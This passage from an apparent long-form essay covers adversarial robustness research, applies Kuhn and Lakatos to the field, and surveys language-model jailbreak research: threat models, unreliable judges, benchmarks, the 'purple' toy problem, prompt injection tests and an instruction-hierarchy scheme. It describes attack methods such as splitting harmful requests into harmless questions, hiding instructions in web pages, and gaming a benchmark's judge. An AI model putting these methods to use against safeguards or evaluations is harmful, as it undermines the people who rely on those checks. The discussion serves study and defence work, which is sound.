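The 2024 network minimised essentially the objective that Mądry and colleagues had proposed in 2017. It trained on PGD attacks with ten steps instead of seven, and used the TRADES loss and several general improvements in training methods. The largest change was in the data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, ten thousand times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set, with seven synthetic images for every real one.

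The synthetic images came from generative models, networks that learn to produce new images like those in a dataset. One network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the 2023 leader. RobustBench marks models that use additional real data, because such data clearly improves accuracy both with and without an attack.

Network size explains only part of a model's rank. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists the architectures and ranks of several CIFAR-10 models. Two use the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, but ranked 5th and 43rd. A model with less than a fifth as many weights ranked 9th.

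The results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that, of the most recent gain of about three points, roughly one came from using the same amount of computation better and two came from using more. The 2023 network of 267 million weights had reached 70.69%. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%. More computation then raised the best score to 73.71%. The modified network design of 2023 had added 0.4 points.

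This comparison covers only the last step, and the line between ideas and resources isn't sharp. Researchers had to discover that generated images help a network become robust and work out how to use hundreds of millions of them. Unlike the ideas behind the broken defences, this one improved the supply of training data and left the basic method alone, so it didn't depend on confusing the attacker.

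### A predicted ceiling near 90%

To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, for a total of 233 combinations of network and dataset. Slightly rearranged, one of their formulas is

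L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^p / D^β + E(1 + FID)^q

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. FID measures how much the generated images differ from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more data shrinks the second. The third remains no matter how large the network and dataset are, though more realistic generated images reduce it.

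The formula accurately predicted the loss on two datasets that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also implies that the best use of additional computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computation, the network should be about nine times as large and the dataset about eleven times as large.

According to this formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model had needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

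That estimate extends the formula almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the data. A slightly different predicted ceiling would also change the estimate by a large factor, because estimated human performance lies close to that ceiling, where each further fraction of a point takes enormously more computation. The more reliable conclusion is that the current method gains very little from each increase in scale. Bartoldson and colleagues called for more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

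### What people see in the altered images

To investigate why a network with unlimited resources would still fail on one image in ten, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions and rated their confidence as high or low.

The three people were right on about 64% of these images. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was 85.31%.

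The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. Some of them no longer showed any clear object, while 39% of them showed the wrong object clearly enough that most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

This is direct evidence against the assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout a ball of radius 8/255. If an attack makes a picture look like a bird and the network calls it a bird, the benchmark counts that as an error. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give labels that people would reject.

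The study was small, and the participants worked on the project. They were more accurate on the unaltered images but still made mistakes, so some of the images were already hard to classify. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not the participants. Other researchers had found that images designed to fool a robust network mislead people more easily, so the problem may grow as defences improve.

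### Sixteen thousand papers

In 2021 RobustBench counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Carlini's public list of such papers had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which introduces a continuation of the list. By 1 September 2026, Waseda had added 2,806 papers, bringing the total to about 16,500.

These totals overstate the work on norm-bounded image classification, the problem this literature began with, because they also count papers on other problems. A program trained on Carlini's entries selects the new papers, and its selections for August 2026 include attacks on language models, robots and search systems.

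Other researchers can probably build directly on little of this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the field's main preprint server over ten years, looking for defences to collect. They kept 211 that certainly described a defence, came with code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code for only 46.

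Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, and the researchers stressed that they weren't accusing anyone of error. But it is hard to check or improve a defence that nobody can run.

### Letting AI agents do the breaking

The collection was meant to test whether AI agents could take over the work of attacking defences. An agent here is a language model that can read files, write programs and run them. It must alter 1,000 images, within the usual budget, so that the defended classifier gets them wrong. The collection contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

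The agents had to follow the steps a human attacker would take: get the defence to produce predictions, make the whole computation differentiable, try a one-step attack, and then extend it to PGD. In the first published results, the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences, respectively. It never found the correct remedy for a masked gradient that pointed in a useless direction. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow.

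The results improved within months. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Those models date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents discovered attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods.

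If agents become reliable at designing adaptive attacks, they could remove one cause of the broken defences. In the first tests, trying to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, reviewers could require an adaptive attack on every submitted defence without finding an expert to design it. A failed attempt would still be weak evidence that a defence works, since the agent might have missed the right attack.

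### Unsolved, but partly cumulative

Bartoldson and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 problem "simple, long-studied, yet still unsolved", and few researchers would disagree. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats it as open in its title. In 2024 Carlini wrote that the field was in "a mid-life crisis of sorts". Researchers had chosen their problems because they looked tractable, failed to solve them in a decade, and then found that machine learning had become useful enough for harder problems to matter more.

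Some of the work was cumulative, including the research on adversarial training. The 2017 method survived repeated attacks, other researchers improved its loss function and training data, and the 2024 model combines those improvements. If the estimate of about 90% for human accuracy is the right target, adversarial training had by 2024 closed roughly three-fifths of the gap between its 2017 result and that target.

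Most of the other defences that researchers attacked had no such successors. Attackers did learn from those failures which mistakes to look for, and AutoAttack and the guidelines preserve some of that knowledge. But papers at leading conferences still contained the same mistakes in 2024, so the knowledge had accumulated among specialists without reaching everyone who designed or reviewed defences.

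Networks still have room to improve on the benchmark, even though many of their remaining errors are on images that no longer match their labels. In the human study, removing these invalid images raised the best network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, leaving a gap of about 17 points.

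## Does this research fit Kuhn's account of normal science?

A problem unsolved for a decade can still belong to normal science. Kuhn thought that no paradigm still guiding research has solved all its problems, and that each begins as little more than a promise of success, based on a few incomplete examples. The mixed record of norm-bounded research is therefore not enough to show whether it fits his account. The better evidence is how researchers chose their problems, judged proposed solutions and reacted to failure.

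### An achievement that others copied

In the chapters that begin with *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn says that a paradigm gains its status by being better than its competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues fits this description well. In 2017 the acute problem was that new attacks kept defeating new defences, and adversarial training withstood them. Like Franklin's theory of electricity, it was only a partial success but left plenty of work for others. The best network of 2024 was still trained to minimise nearly the same objective.

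Much of the later work also resembles the routine research that Kuhn describes. He notes that some scientists made great reputations by finding more precise ways to measure a known kind of fact. AutoAttack is a contribution of this type, because it gave more reliable values for a quantity that papers already reported. Another routine task is finding quantitative laws, such as Joule's formula for the heat produced by an electric current. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues, which relate robustness to network size and data, have a similar role.

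The field's rules also fit Kuhn's account. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn points out that a child who arranges jigsaw pieces into an attractive picture hasn't solved the jigsaw. Similarly, under the 2019 guidelines, someone who fools a classifier by rotating an image hasn't broken a defence that claims only L∞ robustness. Kuhn also says that a scientist who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must show, from accepted optical theory, that its readings really are wavelengths. If some part of the apparatus is too poorly understood for that, colleagues may conclude that the scientist has measured nothing. Specialists take the same view of a robust accuracy of 60% if the attack used to measure it was weak.

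Kuhn writes in *The Response to Crisis* that failure to solve a puzzle discredits the scientist and not the theory. Carlini and colleagues responded similarly to failed defences. They observed that most proposed defences were soon shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely, and they blamed this largely on the difficulty of testing security, so they recommended testing defences better on the same problem.

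This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any well-run competition has rules and treats a loss as the competitor's failure. It shows that norm-bounded research resembled puzzle-solving, which is not enough to establish that the field had a shared paradigm.

A better sign of normal science is that researchers agreed on the problem without agreeing on why it mattered. Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to study defences: to stop real attackers, to find out how badly a system can fail, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. People with any of these aims could work on the norm-bounded problem. Kuhn thought that paradigms usually work this way, and that scientists can share one for years without agreeing on what justifies it.

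### A puzzle that may have no solution

In Kuhn's account, scientists doing normal science are assured that their puzzles have solutions, so only a lack of ingenuity should keep them from finding one. Researchers who studied norm-bounded adversarial examples had no such assurance.

Human vision is the best reason to hope that a solution exists, since people still recognise most pictures after a change of 8/255. But the people in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues scored well below 100%, and Carlini and colleagues add that people who see an image only briefly seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. Even perfect human performance would not prove that a network trained on CIFAR-10 could match it. There may be no solution that keeps acceptable accuracy on ordinary images.

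Individual papers arguably fit Kuhn's account. Most tried to beat the previous best score rather than solve the whole problem, and a slightly higher score was usually within reach. Kuhn counts improved solutions to old problems as normal science. But the assurance of a solution then covers only the next small gain, and gives no reason to think that the gains will add up to a robust classifier.

### A formula without a theory

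Kuhn's examples of paradigms include "law, theory, application, and instrumentation together". Norm-bounded research had applications and instruments, but its central formula isn't a law. The min-max objective describes what a defender wants to achieve, whereas a law such as Newton's second describes how bodies move. The objective would be just as valid a goal if no network could reach it.

Researchers also didn't agree on a theory of why adversarial examples exist. A paradigm can work despite such disagreement. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consists of two fluids, where Franklin had assumed one, and electricians remained divided for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, so both sides kept using the rest of Franklin's theory.

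Explanations of adversarial examples differ in what they imply for defences. If networks fail because they are nearly linear, changing their design might help, but if the data contain fragile but useful patterns, even a very different design may learn them. Designers of defences could mostly ignore this dispute because their work didn't depend on its outcome. As a result, they rarely compared a theory's predictions with nature, which Kuhn considered one of the main jobs of normal science.

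### Leaders who doubted the problem

According to Kuhn, debates about legitimate problems and standards are frequent before a field has a paradigm, almost disappear during normal science, and return around a revolution. Researchers began debating the norm ball within about a year of the 2017 paper and never stopped. The guidelines for testing norm-bounded defences called the Lp threat model "highly limited", and Carlini and colleagues defended it only as a useful exercise.

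Kuhn says that a profession ignores those who refuse to accept its new paradigm, but here the doubters included some of the best-known people in the specialty. Goodfellow, for example, helped write both the guidelines and the 2018 critique. Many researchers evidently worked on the problem because it was well defined, without believing that it described a real danger. Kuhn expected scientists to follow a paradigm because they were confident in it, so he says little about people who work within one they openly doubt.

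Kuhn argued that scientists learn mainly by imitating solved problems, and that explicit rules become important when they lose confidence in those solutions. The long checklist of guidelines could therefore be a sign that the shared examples had stopped working. A simpler explanation is that the specialty was growing fast and many newcomers had no background in security. They needed written rules because they hadn't learned the craft from anyone.

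Researchers who studied attacks on machine learning also never all adopted the norm ball. In Kuhn's account, older schools gradually disappear once a new synthesis attracts most of the next generation, but the security researchers who had worked on spam and malware since 2004 kept their own methods and went on publishing. Kuhn would allow us to treat them as a neighbouring specialty with its own exemplars, but the norm ball would then be the paradigm of only one group working on adversarial examples.

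Thousands of papers and a public leaderboard are weaker evidence of a paradigm in this field than they would be in physics. Kuhn associated a field's first paradigm with new journals and societies, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside the field. Most researchers who proposed defences said they were meeting such a need.

### Leaving without a crisis

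In *Crisis and the Emergence of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn writes that astronomers before Copernicus could remove any particular error in Ptolemy's system by adjusting its circles. But the system's complexity was growing much faster than its accuracy, and an error corrected in one place tended to reappear in another. Norm-bounded research had both problems. Small gains in robust accuracy came to need enormous amounts of data, and a network trained to resist L∞ changes could still be easy to fool with L1 changes.

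Yet these failures didn't cause a crisis in Kuhn's sense. In his examples, scientists lost confidence because they failed at problems they had thought were solved or almost solved. He adds that failure with a new sort of problem is "often disappointing but never surprising". Nobody had thought adversarial robustness was solved, so a decade of failure was disappointing but not surprising.

Attacked images that no longer match their labels are better candidates for anomalies, because they contradict the formulation's assumption that changes within the budget preserve the correct label. Researchers who learn of such images can remove them, reduce the budget or carry on as before. All three reactions fit Kuhn's account of normal science. Physicists knew for a long time that Mercury's motion disagreed with Newton's theory, and nobody seriously questioned the theory because of it.

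Researchers' move to language models is harder to fit into Kuhn's account. He held that scientists reject a paradigm only when they accept another, after comparing both with nature and with each other. Researchers who began to study jailbreaks stopped working on the robustness of image classifiers without having solved that problem or replaced it with a new formulation.

Kuhn does describe crises that end in a similar way, with scientists concluding that a problem is beyond them and leaving it to a later generation with better tools. But that happens only after even radical new approaches have failed. Carlini instead attributed the change in his own field to machine learning becoming useful enough for harder problems to matter more. Kuhn acknowledged that outside events can be immensely important, but he thought that in a mature science they mainly affect when and where a breakdown occurs.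 Here, an outside event, the arrival of useful language models, seems to have been the main cause of the change.

The move may also have been easy because researchers didn't have to give up their larger framework. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, propose that "model-types" such as deep learning, graphical models and support vector machines guide and organise machine learning research, somewhat as paradigms do in Kuhn's account. Image classifiers and language models both use deep learning, so researchers could move from one to the other and keep most of their tools, including gradient attacks and the min-max objective. Kuhn remarks that theories such as geometric optics become tools for engineers once they have solved nearly all their problems, but the methods of norm-bounded research became tools for other work while their original problem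 was still open.

On balance, the research fits Kuhn's narrow sense of "paradigm", a concrete achievement that others model their work on. It doesn't fit the broad sense well, because the researchers had no common theory, many of them doubted the problem, and they left it for reasons that had little to do with their progress.

### A research programme in Lakatos's sense

Dotan and Milli also compare their model-types with the research programmes of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who wanted to keep Kuhn's attention to history but thought scientists need better reasons for changing their minds. Lakatos held that a programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to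 be true. It is degenerating if they only explain away failures. Rival programmes normally exist side by side, so a scientist can reasonably leave a degenerating programme for a more successful one.

Suppose the hard core of norm-bounded research is that a trustworthy classifier must give the right label everywhere in a small ball around each input, and that suitable training can produce such a classifier. Loss functions, training data, network designs and the exact size of the ball then belong to the protective belt. When a defence failed, researchers changed something in the belt and tried again, much as Lakatos would expect.

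Some of these changes did lead to successful predictions. For example, the theory of non-robust features predicted that a classifier could learn from images that look mislabelled, and Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula held up on new datasets.

Other parts of the work look degenerating. The defence in the 2024 security paper, for instance, was patched repeatedly after Carlini broke it. The hope that robustness would carry over to attacks outside the ball also mostly failed. The work was therefore progressive as a study of how networks learn but closer to degenerating as a way of securing real systems, although adversarial training made slow progress towards its own target.

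This verdict depends on what counts as the hard core. If the core includes pixel norms, then training with a learned similarity measure or with attacks on a network's internal activations belongs to a rival programme, and researchers who switched were leaving the old one. If the core is only the idea of training against the worst change in some bounded set, these methods are adjustments to the protective belt and the programme is still active. Lakatos's scheme gives no clear rule for choosing between these descriptions. He also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it might recover.

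### An easy problem to publish on

Incentives may explain the norm ball's popularity without any philosophy of science. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post that summarises the 2018 critique, asks why researchers did so much work for such doubtful gains. It suggests that the problem was easy to take up because one short equation defines it and nobody needs domain knowledge to work on it. Researchers need to understand how programs work and how criminals rewrite them to defend a malware detector, but not to defend a CIFAR-10 classifier.

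The author also thinks the papers were fun. A change too small to see makes an otherwise capable program call a panda a gibbon or a car an ostrich, which is funny and reassures people that they are still superior to machines. The author labels all this as speculation and offers no data.

The suggestion plausibly explains why so many people joined, but it is less successful at explaining what they found. Easy entry applies equally to the defences that collapsed and to adversarial training, so it can't explain why adversarial training survived. It also doesn't clearly compete with Kuhn's account, because he too thought that the challenge of puzzles attracts scientists. He said that a puzzle need not be interesting or important in itself, and that a specialty's problems can fascinate "the proper sort of addict". But Kuhn believed that this attraction made scientists study a small part of nature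 in great depth, whereas on the incentive reading it may only produce papers.

Incentives can also influence what people count as progress. Dotan and Milli argue that major shifts in machine learning, including the rise of deep learning, always depend partly on values, even when people mistake them for objective progress. In this smaller specialty, too, someone who measures progress by robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 has decided that comparable results matter more than realistic attacks. That choice may be reasonable, but no experiment on CIFAR-10 could show that it is right.

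### Evidence that would separate the readings

The three readings lead to different expectations about matters that researchers could investigate.

| | Kuhn | Lakatos | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people leave the problem | After a successor has dealt with it better | When it stops producing new findings and a rival produces more | When papers become easier to write on something else |
| Who leaves first | Those most convinced by the successor | Those who follow the findings most closely | Groups that can't afford the computation |
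| What they take with them | The exemplar, even where it is costly to apply | Methods that led to successful predictions | Whatever is cheapest to state and run |

One could start by sorting the entries in Carlini's public list of papers by year, dataset and threat model to see when the share on norm-bounded image classification began to fall. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the best CIFAR-10 score kept rising until 2024. A sharp fall in 2023 would suggest that researchers left a problem they were still making progress on because something else had become more attractive. A fall that began only after the scores stalled would fit Lakatos better, but it would also fit the incentive reading, because further gains required a lot of computing power by then. One could separate these two readings by checking whether groups with little computing power left earlier than groups with a lot.

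The same list could help test whether specialists recognised progress as it happened. One could ask them which results from 2017 to 2019 now seem important, and compare their answers with how often other papers cited each result at the time. If most of the heavily cited defences turned out not to work, citations in those years were a poor guide to progress, which would favour the incentive reading.

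The methods researchers borrowed don't yet show whether Kuhn's account fits. Xhonneux and colleagues moved the norm ball from pixels to a language model's embeddings, which copied the exemplar quite closely. But they did this to save computation, so both Kuhn's reading and the incentive reading can explain it. The evidence for Kuhn's reading would be clearer if researchers kept using the ball even when a method that needed less computation worked as well.

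For now, the exemplar explains why so many of the papers resemble one another, and incentives are a likely reason there were so many. The timing of researchers' departure from the programme also seems to fit incentives better than a reasoned judgement that it had degenerated, but this rests mainly on Carlini's recollection.

### Should alignment researchers want a paradigm?

People in AI alignment have argued about whether their field should try to become more like research on norm-bounded adversarial examples. The appeal is that a specialist who reads that a network has 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, knows what the claim means and how to check it, whoever wrote it. Readers of a new alignment paper often have to start with the author's name and work out which school of thought the paper belongs to. Some people conclude that alignment can't be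 solved until researchers agree on problems and standards and can do normal science.

Others think that adopting a single paradigm now would be a mistake. The field might build one on a basic concept such as agency, hoping that fully understanding what it is to pursue goals would make the rest easy. But in the history of science, first paradigms have often been unable to answer the questions that later scientists considered fundamental, and replacing them has taken decades or centuries. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon can't rely on having that much time. If the field instead worked only on one precise version of the alignment problem, it could make rapid progress while leaving out what matters most.

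The norm ball shows that this second danger is real, because researchers who adopted it fixed the attacker, the permitted changes and the measure of success before anyone knew whether robustness to small changes would carry over to larger ones. On this view, alignment should allow several paradigms at once, and some researchers should keep examining the assumptions behind each. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone is demanding a single paradigm. In their experience, people who call the field preparadigmatic mostly mean that it is confusing.

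Another suggestion is that a field should care less about reaching the paradigm stage and more about being able to leave it. A healthy field would form a paradigm, notice when it stops working and form another. To do this, its members need a reliable way to agree on what counts as progress. Researchers studying norm-bounded examples had one in RobustBench. A public score like this makes agreement easy, but people may start to pursue the score itself, and they can't tell from a rising score whether the problem is still worth solving.

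Researchers also disagree about how a paradigm forms. Franklin won over the other electricians by explaining the Leyden jar, which had puzzled them too. If alignment is similar, a school will do better to find out which problems its rivals consider important and solve one of them than to spend more time explaining its assumptions and terms to them, as some researchers want. Adversarial training did something like this for defences, in a specialty where everyone could at least agree that a defence had failed.

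Critics of Kuhn's vocabulary object that his evidence consists mostly of selected historical cases. They say they know of no study that has defined "paradigm" and "normal science" in measurable terms and tested his claims on science since the 1960s. Alignment also aims to build something that works, so engineering is a more natural comparison than physics, and engineers commonly use several approaches to the same problem.

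In *empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth raise a related doubt about agent foundations, the part of alignment that studies agency in the abstract. They find it closer to mathematics than to science, so they are unsure what a paradigm for it would be. One definition they consider is any set of methods that people generally agree solves problems. By that definition, norm-bounded attacks qualify more easily than defences, since PGD finds errors in most classifiers.

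The label "preparadigmatic" also has practical effects. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a forum discussion, includes the worry that outsiders will think it describes people who sit around being confused for years. A contributor to another discussion, *paradigm building from first principles*, suspects that the label can be too comfortable, because a community without a paradigm can avoid policy proposals that might divide its members or upset wealthy donors. The contributor was writing about the effective altruism movement, which has supported much alignment work. These remarks are reasons to use the word carefully, but they aren't evidence about the state of the research.

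The label may also be too broad. In a manuscript on the role of values in alignment research, Leonard Dung argues that some strands of empirical alignment work are already unified and distinctive enough for philosophers of science to study. This can be true even though alignment as a whole lacks a paradigm. But norm-bounded research was at least as unified as any of these strands, and its researchers still disagreed about whether they had chosen the right problem.

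## Does language-model safety need a bounded problem of its own?

In 2024 Carlini gave alignment researchers a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on "this one small problem", and that his listeners had a harder problem and maybe less time (quoted in Willison, 2024).

People draw opposite lessons from that record. Some want researchers who study language models to find small, exact problems of their own, because they expect progress on vague ones to be even slower. Others think researchers have already put enough effort into the norm ball and should work on the failures that matter, even if these are hard to measure.

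### Why harmful text has no norm ball

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) describe the difficulty in a position paper on large language models (LLMs), *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. An earlier workshop version had a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

A norm ball around a picture of a cat makes sense because the correct label depends on the picture. If someone replaces the cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right, so researchers limited the size of the change to keep the correct label fixed. But a developer may want a language model never to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt. In that case there is no original prompt from which to measure a distance, and no change to the prompt, however large, makes the explanation acceptable.

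Some researchers think defending a language model is easier because it only has to avoid certain answers, whereas an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. For example, a burglar planning a break-in might ask only how a lock works.

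"Harmful" also has no formal definition. A program can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but it can't check with certainty whether an answer is harmful. Early jailbreak studies searched the answer for set phrases. Most researchers now use another language model, called a judge, to assess the answer. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence, counts any prompt as a successful jailbreak if an automated evaluator labels the answer unsafe. Judging harm is hard for people too, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

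Text is also harder to search than pixels, because tokens are discrete and a prompt can be almost any length. Rando and colleagues describe the automated methods as close to random search and report that human experts still find better attacks. Defenders therefore lack an automated attack as dependable as PGD, and a person may still break a language model after an automated attack fails.

Researchers' threat models for language models limit the attacker's access, not the size of a change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, considers both black-box and white-box attackers. Neither may retrain the model or write the beginning of its answer, but both may submit any prompt.

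Other studies let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be pointless with an image classifier, because anyone can make one inaccurate by retraining it. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model doesn't mind if the model becomes worse at everything else.

Some limit on which prompts count as attacks still seems necessary. If a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the answer is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed rule for setting this limit.

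### What shared benchmarks settle

Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, tried to give jailbreak research common standards. HarmBench has a test set of 400 harmful requests, sorted into categories, and a language model trained to judge the answers. JailbreakBench is an open benchmark whose team included Tramèr and AutoAttack's co-designer, Croce. If everyone uses the same requests and the same judge, nobody can improve a result by choosing easier requests or a looser definition of success.

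In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) consider HarmBench the most comprehensive of these benchmarks and say it corrected many earlier flaws. But they object that existing benchmarks ignore large differences between attacks, such as how natural the prompts look, and leave out adaptive attacks. A benchmark also can't keep a commercial model fixed. Developers update their models without notice and often patch them against newly reported attacks, so two teams that test a model a month apart may be testing different versions.

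The judge is a further source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose corresponding author is Leo Schwinn, compared four judges with human ratings. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and used five attack methods on four models. They kept only the answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the answers harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

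The researchers then tested the four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. For requests with no attack added, HarmBench's own judge judged about 45% of one model's answers correctly and 58% of another's. On some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so agreement among them was not reliable evidence that they were right.

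The title overstates the problem a little. Most jailbreak attempts end in an obvious refusal, and the researchers had removed those, so the judges' accuracy on all answers must be higher. But the remaining cases largely determine which attack looks best. One of the five methods generates up to 10,000 answers per request and counts as successful if the judge marks any of them as harmful. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, the attack has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed even when all 10,000 answers are harmless.

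To correct for such errors, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed. If people confirmed 20% of the verdicts for an attack with a reported success rate of 90%, its corrected rate would be 18%. That is lower than the 24% for an attack with a reported rate of 40% and a confirmed share of 60%. In the paper's main example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

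The paper proposes a smaller test, ReliableBench, of the 41 requests on which judges are most accurate. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, but it also removes the requests whose answers are hardest to judge, which may include subtle harms such as propaganda. Researchers again have to choose between a problem they can measure and the one they care about.

A defender could exploit even a perfectly consistent judge. Rando and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that a defender could run the benchmark's judge on the model's answers and withhold everything it marks as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

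### Two arguments for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues see at least two good reasons to study attacks, and think each paper should make clear which one motivates it. One is to find vulnerabilities in real systems. A vague problem is acceptable for this purpose if the possible harm is clear and immediate, because showing that people can manipulate a model into giving dangerous answers is useful even without an exact measure of danger. Another is scientific understanding, for which they recommend formal sub-problems, like the norm ball, that researchers can study rigorously.

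They argue that an exact problem lets researchers measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results. They also argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully limited problems have little hope with broader ones. Carlini's talk offers some support. He said that researchers know more about evaluating the robustness of image classifiers than about anything else in the field, yet even there leading conferences accepted badly tested defences. Such mistakes would be harder to find without an exact definition of a break.

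However, failure on the small, norm-bounded problem is a stronger reason to distrust a model by itself than to expect the whole system around it to fail. Solving that problem requires one network that classifies every input in the ball correctly, but a company can protect a service without such a network. Facebook's spam defences, for instance, rely on several layers and don't need any single classifier to be robust.

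In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue that the failures of the past decade arose because researchers aimed to improve target metrics and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation. As a result, researchers kept proposing defences that only seemed to work. Schwinn and colleagues see the same danger in research on language models. They ask for simpler objectives and for leaderboards, and suggest replacing harmfulness with a proxy such as a hidden key that the model must protect. A program can check whether an answer contains the key, so nobody would have to decide what counts as harm.

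Research on image classifiers supports part of this diagnosis. An exact objective alone did not stop researchers from publishing defences that failed, and scores became more trustworthy once AutoAttack and RobustBench had standardised the tests. But AutoAttack could serve as a common test because automated attacks on image classifiers are strong. A leaderboard for language models would have to rely on weaker automated attacks, so a defence could rank highly just because those attacks failed to break it. Adding human attackers would make the test stronger but harder to repeat.

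Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their position after a year. No review seems to have appeared by October 2026, though Schwinn has continued to work on measurement. He and several colleagues released *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox for robustness research that supplied the attacks for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study of judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is good evidence that the measurement problem is real, but not that simpler objectives solve it.

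That would require comparing defences developed on simple, standardised problems with defences developed in the usual way. If independent attackers broke the first group much less often, Schwinn and colleagues would have a strong case.

### Small problems proposed so far

The simplest proposal, from *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024), defines an answer as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". A defence can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it doesn't enforce a correct definition. Since the definition in this problem is perfect, every failure must come from enforcement.

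Kim and colleagues trained three models to avoid the word "purple", and included attacks in the training. The models then avoided it on at least 99% of ordinary questions chosen to invite it. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the training, the models avoided it at most 8.7% of the time. Defences that altered or screened the prompt also failed, but a filter that blocked any answer containing the word worked.

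This result suggests that defenders should check a model's answers instead of relying only on training it to behave. It also shows the toy problem's limits, because the filter is only as good as its definition, and nobody has a perfect definition of harm. When Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to existing safety benchmarks, filtering answers by each benchmark's own definition nearly solved them. They concluded that those benchmarks test how well a definition is enforced, and that the definitions need more work.

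Some studies of prompt injection use a similar test. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) tests resistance with injected instructions to print the word "Hacked" and counts an attack as successful if the word appears. The outcome is easy to check, but printing a word is much simpler than most things an attacker would want a model to do.

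The most developed proposal is OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to respect an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the people and programs whose messages a model receives. The company that runs the model ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user, and the output of tools such as search engines.

Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that the i-th source in the ranking would accept. The model goes down the ranking and updates the permitted set:

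Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

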